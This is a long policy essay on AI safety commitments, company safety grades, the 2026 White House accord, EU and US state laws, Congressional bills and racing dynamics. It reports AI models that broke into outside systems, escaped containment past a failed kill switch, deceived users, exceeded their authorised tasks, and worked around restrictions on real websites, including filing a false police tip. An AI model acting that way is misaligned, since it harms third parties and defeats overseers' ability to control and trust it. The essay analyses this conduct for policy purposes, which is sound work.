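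The scoring method counts a promise as unmet if the company has published nothing about it. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, but a low score there could mean either careless security or a sensible reluctance to publish details that could help thieves. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir is among the companies with no points in the text but has full marks in the table. Companies scored highest on watermarks, at 92%, partly because those that make no audio or image models got the points automatically.

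Vague wording made other points hard to award. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The two scorers initially agreed 76% of the time, about halfway between the 50% expected from coin tosses and complete agreement.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

Sixteen companies made stricter promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, with a deadline and a condition for stopping. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company tests for severe risks and at what threshold a risk becomes intolerable. If the company could not keep a model's risks below that threshold, it would not develop or release the model.

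A framework is a set of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company must block such requests and secure the model's weights before release. In its 2023 policy, one of the earliest, Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. But each company chose its own tests and thresholds and judged its own results.

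About a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by the spring of 2025. xAI released a draft, promised to finish it within three months, and missed the deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Neither company seems to have faced consequences beyond embarrassment.

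The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts". In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change publicly. All four companies had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military use.

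A pledge to pause doesn't constrain a company while its models are far below the danger level, and companies rewrote their pledges as their models became more capable. That doesn't prove bad faith, since thresholds set in 2023 were guesses about models that nobody had built. But outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company changed a rule because it was mistaken or because it was inconvenient. It would be easier to tell if each new rule applied only to models whose training began after the company published it.

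### Grading nine companies

The index is also the best recent attempt to compare companies. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using public documents and the institute's survey. The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0. In the table, the Seoul column comes from the list of signatories in Wang and colleagues, and the survey column from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

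| Company | Signed at Seoul | Answered the survey | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | Yes | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | No | D | F (0.65) |
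| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F (0.33) |

Signing at Seoul is a poor indicator of the quality of a company's framework. Mistral signed but got a failing grade, and Alibaba, which did not sign, got the same grade as Z.ai, which did.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering may raise a grade by giving reviewers more evidence, or companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer. Z.ai, which answered, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't. This suggests that answering doesn't help much on its own, though one pair of companies is weak evidence. Letter grades exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed the higher grade by only 0.02 points.

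Critics can object to the choice of reviewers. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its worries. No company scored above a D+ for "existential safety", which covers loss of control. Reviewers who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology might have given that category less weight or left it out. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says companies already discuss the index internally, but he has an interest in its influence.

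Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The objection has some merit for indicators designed for companies that run their own models and can watch how people use them. It is less convincing for the F on frameworks, because a company can publish its danger thresholds whether or not it releases the weights. Meta, which has released many open-weight models, got a C-.

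A more basic problem is that both studies largely measure what companies disclose, and a company can disclose a great deal without making its models any safer. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how individual models perform in use. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same month that OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. According to a *New York Times* report that Basu described, OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

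Disclosure is still useful because nobody can catch a company breaking a rule it never published. Counting incidents would not be a better measure, since a company that looks hard for failures and reports them would seem more dangerous than one that does not. To learn whether safeguards work, independent evaluators have to test them inside the company.

### Badges, laptops and auditors

The plan for embedded evaluators that Amodei published and Anthropic adopted in September 2026 offered roughly that. The evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called the plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

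Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that such audits would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settled the measures and made them public. Other critics asked how independent the evaluators could be and who would set their standards. An evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason not to upset it. If either company took back the badges, it would lose some trust but face no other penalty.

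The White House accord of 29 September covers similar ground in less detail. Mascellino set out its four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
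3. **An independent external auditor** or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A committee of independent directors** receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that faults get fixed.

The accord gave no dates. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October. The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the deadlines below, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

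| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have a committee of independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the promises of 2023, but Stan noted that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The order of the steps is also awkward, because companies will hire auditors a month before the companies' standards are due, and the directors could meet before there is much compliance to review. Unlike ordinary auditors, these auditors may have to use standards that their client wrote. Because the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, a company that never holds it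 has arguably kept its word.

TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of a penalty, and added that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Existing law might provide some protection, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, possibly including one that falsely claims to have been audited. But when Trump named the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

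After studying the 2023 promises, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public verify the results. The accord suits its signatories fairly well, because it concerns frontier models and has only six of them, though Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, are not included. The December deadlines made it more precise. It has improved little on verification, because the public may learn that a company has hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

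### Three decisions in the autumn of 2026

Between 28 September and 9 October, the public learned of three decisions that are better evidence of the companies' conduct than their promises are.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

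This is the clearest case of an internal rule changing what a company did. It was expensive because OpenAI had no new flagship to sell until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Two things weaken the case as evidence of concern for safety. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too. Also, nobody had required OpenAI to set that standard or keep to it.

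The attack on Hugging Face may have made OpenAI stricter, because the agent had done on a larger scale what the tests found in the new model. A TechSpot headline from about the same time reported another incident that may have had the same effect, in which OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. Public pressure could also have contributed, since the decision came two weeks after Altman endorsed a slower pace. A dated copy of the release standard would help to separate these causes. If OpenAI wrote the standard before July, neither the attack nor the September debate can have prompted it, though either could have made managers more willing to apply it.

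On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press (2026) reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

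Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policy. OpenAI says the dismissals resulted from an internal rule and had nothing to do with the public debate. That could be true, because an AI company has good reasons to control who sees its security details, and a safety researcher can break such a rule like anyone else. But the dismissals make Altman's offer of the previous month look less generous. An evaluator with a badge still depends on employees to explain what is in the files and where to look, and employees who have seen three colleagues dismissed may say less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by stating what its staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

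On the same day, Anthropic (2026) announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

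A series of incidents led to this change. The accord may have added some pressure, since Anthropic had promised ten days earlier to stop its models from entering systems in unintended ways, but the company had enough reason to act without it. The suspension should make testing safer for everyone else. However, a model that behaves well in a sealed test might behave differently once customers give it access to the real internet. Anthropic will need convincing imitations of real websites to keep its tests informative.

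### Whether voluntary promises are worth having

The main argument for voluntary measures is speed. The six companies agreed on deadlines nine weeks after signing the accord, and Congress passed no law on the subject in that time. Another argument is that company researchers know their models better than any legislator does, and Anthropic had published rules for dangerous capabilities before governments asked for them. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a goal, which a detailed law might prevent.

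Promises can also become a template for law. The companies meant the 2023 commitments to last only until regulations replaced them, and the accord says its steps may eventually belong in legislation. This has already happened once, when California required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks like those promised at Seoul. A law that copies existing practice is easier to write, and companies that already comply have less reason to oppose it.

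The argument against voluntary promises is that companies can break or rewrite them without penalty, as they did with their pledges to pause. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks Duball quoted, that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harms. Promises might delay such measures by persuading politicians that the problem is under control, but this is hard to show for 2026, because Congress was deadlocked and Trump opposed federal legislation anyway.

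Companies seem to keep the promises that require the least of them. All sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing risk information with the government, by giving a federal institute access to their models. A government with limited time would therefore do best to leave forums and general reports to the companies and use the law for promises that require more, such as outside testing or delaying a release.

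A company could keep its 31 December promise of an audit with little scrutiny by hiring a friendly firm to write a confidential memo. Each of the six companies could rule that out by publishing its contract with the auditor.

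## What laws and international agreements followed

In December 2026, no federal law in the United States required the six companies to publish their auditors' contracts. The European Union and California had binding rules for the most capable AI models, and New York's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no duties for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Governments and the European Parliament added them during negotiations that ended a year after ChatGPT's launch. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents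 and guard against theft. The Commission can fine a company or order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act reflects the debate over superintelligence. Recitals are the opening paragraphs of an EU law, which help courts interpret it but impose no duties. This one lists risks that developers should attend to, including problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. A model that trains other models is close to the machine Good described, which designs other machines.

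In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to check their models for a list of risks, including the capacity to "self-replicate". That October the G7 countries published a code of conduct for AI developers with a very similar list, which added the training of other models. The recital repeats much of the G7's list. The idea therefore reached European law partly through a text that AI companies had agreed to, so it is hard to credit campaigners alone.

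A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the Act. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

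The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so they may not cover a model that only the company's own researchers use. This gap matters to the singularity debate because an intelligence explosion would probably start with such a model.

### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, came more directly out of the debate. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction, helped draft an earlier bill, SB 1047. After vetoing that bill in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended transparency, outside checks and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 largely followed their recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Its findings list loss of control as a possible catastrophe, alongside hacking and biological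 attacks.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes the promise made at Seoul a legal duty. They still write the framework themselves, and can weaken it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

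One provision partly fills the European gap by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight, and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't read these summaries, but officials would have some warning if a company's AI researchers, human or artificial, were losing control of an experiment.

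The July attack on Hugging Face shows a weakness in SB 53's rules on reporting incidents. The law requires a report if a model's escape from control causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materializes, and neither happened in the attack. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could have disputed whether breaking out of a test environment met those conditions.

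New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban, cut the fines and bring the text close to California's law. The agreed version still goes further than California's by setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creating an office to oversee developers.

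| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework |
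| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
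| Status in December 2026 | New models covered since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion. California's is about $1 million, so its law depends much more on companies wanting to avoid public embarrassment.

All three laws use computing power to decide which models they cover, because a company can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. But it is a poor measure of danger if AI mainly improves through better software. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train could then be matched two years later with about 3.3 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold in California and New York. An intelligence explosion driven by software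 would speed this up. The Commission can designate models below its threshold, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year, but both would have to notice the change in time to act.

Other states are following. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a bill on transparency in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. President Trump tried to discourage such laws in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court, though an order can't repeal a state law by itself. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and his colleagues introduced a bill to revoke the order. *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*, from Schatz's office, describes the bill as a defence of states' right to decide.

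### What Congress considered

A few members of Congress reacted to the Hugging Face attack much sooner than their leaders did. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office.

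The FRONTIER Act appeared the same week. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was among its first backers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and duties, including independent audits, that increase with the developer's size. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk, given in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, closely resembles California's and covers murder, assault, extortion, theft and a model that evades its developer's control.

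The bill was stricter than SB 53 about incidents. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that three of the bill's four grounds for reporting an incident required no harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days under an earlier House proposal. The bill would also have required Congress's auditors to check each year whether the companies that audit AI developers were still independent of them. This would have addressed the problems of the friendly firm and the confidential memo better than the White House accord does.

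*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a kill-switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of these proposals to advance.

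The most promising talks involved Cruz, the majority leader John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) gives some of the most direct evidence that a warning affected legislators. It reported that some were "jolted awake" by the resigning Anthropic researcher, who had said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The bill was already in the works, so the warning can only have added urgency. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026,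 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Later that day, while the company heads were at the White House, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Schatz and Andy Kim of New Jersey joined him, according to his news release, which Targeted News Service carried. Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the commerce committee, objected.

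Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have given the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and reported incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they imminently threatened national security. An earlier, less demanding Warner bill gave the National Security Agency 21 days with a model but no power to stop its release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

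Cruz thought the new board would have too much power and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards must deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. His warning about haste was fair, since the bill did not yet have a number, but his own talks had stalled that morning and Congress was about to leave for the election. Schatz asked whether companies approaching the largest share sales in history would regulate themselves at their shareholders' expense. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of his other bills, on hospital cybersecurity and the tax agency's customer service, passed the Senate.

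By 4 December there were three leading proposals, which the newsletter Transformer (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the uniform standards of July.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay the release. If the regulator only had the power to block releases, the model would come out unless an official acted in time. Requiring approval is safer if the model is dangerous, but more expensive if it isn't.

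The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what Amodei asked for in September. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR is right that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the company would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in three years.

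Any of these bills that has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will expire. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

### The executives' warnings in court

Campaigners who had given up waiting for Congress turned to the courts. On 12 November 2026, non-profits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

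To sue under California's unfair competition law, the private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it diverted resources to counter a threat to its mission, which may help Public Citizen. A judge might still say that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry.

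The executives' warnings are better evidence of what the companies knew than of whether the danger is real. They are still awkward for the companies. Defence lawyers who call the warnings exaggerated concede what critics have said for years, but if they call them accurate, they have to explain why their clients keep building the technology. Their most likely answer is the one Vinge predicted, that somebody less careful would build it anyway. It is not clear that this would be a legal defence, even if the companies sincerely believe it.

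The suit also gives executives more reason to mean what they say in public warnings, or to say nothing, because a podcast interview may turn up in a court filing.

### From Bletchley to Manchester

International agreements addressed the fear of losing control of AI earlier than most national laws did. On 26 October 2023, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement in a speech and said that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of a superintelligence. A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm.

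The summit's lasting result was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute, staffed by researchers who could test models for the government. Britain and the United States each announced one, other countries set up their own, and the institutes formed a network after the Seoul summit. Neither the British nor the American institute can compel a company to hand over a model, so both depend on agreements with the companies. They do employ people who can judge a company's claims, which few governments did in 2022.

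The American and British governments then moved away from the word "safety". At the Paris summit in February 2025, both declined to sign the final statement, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the United States renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, but both continued to test models.

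Britain is again seeking an international agreement on AI. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. Good described such a process in 1965, and the British government now gives it as a reason for its foreign policy. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office (2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*.

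Agreement is harder to reach in the G20 than at the 2023 Bletchley summit. The G20 includes Russia, which was not at Bletchley, and works by consensus, so one reluctant member can weaken every sentence of an agreement. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Britain would then enter the negotiations asking other countries for independent checks that its own law does not require.

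A month earlier, on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that institutions, especially international ones, are needed to put them into practice (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, 2026). The record since 2023 supports him. Governments and companies have repeatedly agreed that powerful AI needs testing and oversight, but no international body can inspect a laboratory. A compact could begin to change that if it named an organisation to receive incident reports and gave its staff the right to enter laboratories. If it only restates the need for human control, it will repeat a principle that is already known.

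### Do catastrophic stories distort the law?

Some scholars think governments have paid too much attention to the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction don't make readers care less about present harms. But legislators have limited time and might still neglect those harms.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare manifestos by MIRI, by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster technological progress, and by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. They treat the manifestos as "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared pictures of the future that influence what people think a government can do. In their reading, MIRI's picture leads to central control and Andreessen's to no regulation, while some critics of present harms find the damage so deeply embedded that reform looks futile. They argue that each picture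 narrows the choices by treating AI's path as settled, and they favour a pragmatic approach.

This is a useful warning about rhetoric, but three manifestos aren't evidence of what happened to any law. The warning also doesn't fully fit the texts. By the paper's own account, MIRI wants an "off switch" and DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable, so both think people can still choose. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that scholars of present harms informed the EU's AI Act, which would mean that talk of extinction did not shut those scholars out.

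Bareis and colleagues make the stronger claim that the story of catastrophic AI already creates "political lock-in", meaning that early decisions make later alternatives harder to choose. They cite von der Leyen's speech, Bengio's appointment and SB 1047. These examples show influence, but to show lock-in, Bareis and colleagues would also have to identify a policy that became harder to adopt as a result, and they don't. Their paper mainly reviews 81 academic articles on AI and existential risk, and finds many bold and poorly supported claims. That is a fair reason for legislators to be careful with this literature, but the paper doesn't examine how legislators used it.

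One of their examples is the ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vance, which they say helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Other evidence suggests the opposite. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose Andreessen to represent opposition to regulation. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office, as ABC News recalled, and Vance mocked safety talk in Paris.

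The laws give little support to the charge that concern about future AI distracts from present harms. Most of the EU's AI Act deals with such harms. It bans social scoring, the use of AI to exploit vulnerable people, and systems that infer emotions at work or school. A company that breaks these bans can be fined up to 7% of its turnover, more than twice the maximum for a developer of a frontier model. Even Recital 110, which lists self-replication as a risk, also lists bias and discrimination. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are much narrower, but California covers other harms in other laws, including ones on chatbots and deepfake pornography.

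In Congress, bills on present harms have advanced further than any on superintelligence. A 2025 law makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill to let victims sue, which the Senate passed in January 2026. That spring a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill requiring age checks for chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026).

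The two causes have even helped each other. In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for up to ten years. The ban would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the best American laws for people worried about superintelligence, along with other state AI laws. Campaigners who may never have thought about superintelligence helped defeat the plan, mostly with arguments about present harms. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes a letter from a mother who blames a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, and describes a failed compromise over child safety and the imitation of musicians' voices.

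Some evidence supports the critics. When Britain renamed its safety institute, ministers said it would no longer focus on bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until as late as December 2027, but left the duties for frontier models in place. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

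Nothing in these decisions shows that fear of superintelligence caused them. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and Newsom called the employment bill too broad. Employers had lobbied against that bill, as AI companies had lobbied against SB 1047. The warehouse worker whom O'Sullivan wanted lawmakers to remember lost out in this case mainly because of business opposition, which would have existed even if nobody had written about the singularity.

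## Why warnings stall or speed up the race

Business opposition can defeat a safety bill, but it doesn't explain why companies keep accelerating when their own leaders ask for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came close to explaining this in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published six days before Amodei's essay. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", but that greatly accelerating the field was not necessarily the right choice for researchers as a group. A simple game shows why these two statements are consistent.

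### Why two companies race when both would rather not

Suppose companies A and B each choose between racing and pacing. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. The numbers are invented, and higher ones are better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is greedy or doubts the danger.

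A promise to pace doesn't help, because a company that expects its rival to keep the promise gains by breaking its own. An inspector might help. If the inspector detects racing with probability p, and a detected racer loses d, a company that races while its rival paces can expect 4 − pd. It has no reason to race if this is no more than 3, the payoff when both pace, so pd must be at least 1. The penalty must therefore be at least 2 if the inspector catches half of all cheats, and at least 10, more than twice what a lone racer wins, if the inspector catches a tenth.

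B can also punish A without a fine, by racing in every later round once it catches A racing. A then gets 1 instead of 3 in each of those rounds. With an even chance of detection, one such round is enough to deter A, and with a one-in-ten chance it takes five. But this only works if there are later rounds, and a company that expects its automated researchers to give it an unbeatable lead within a year has little reason to fear what its rival will do the year after. A pact is therefore harder to keep when companies believe in an intelligence explosion, even though that belief is the main reason for wanting one.

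Warnings can also change the payoffs. If racing alone carries a probability q of a disaster that leaves the racer with nothing, racing against a rival that paces is worth 4(1 − q), which falls below 3 once q exceeds one-quarter. Two companies that both believed the risk was that high could pace without an inspector, provided each trusted the other to believe it too. If A still expected B to race, A would race as well. But if the warning also convinces both companies that superintelligence is worth 8 to whoever gets it alone, q must exceed five-eighths before racing against a pacing rival is worth less than 3. An executive who calls superintelligence both the most powerful and the most dangerous invention in history is therefore giving rivals reasons to speed up as well as slow down.

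OpenAI's conduct only partly fits the game. The company says it halted training and tests of its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a training environment. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company facing only the payoffs in the table would not have stopped alone. OpenAI probably feared what its model might do next, and the lawsuits and lost customers that could follow.

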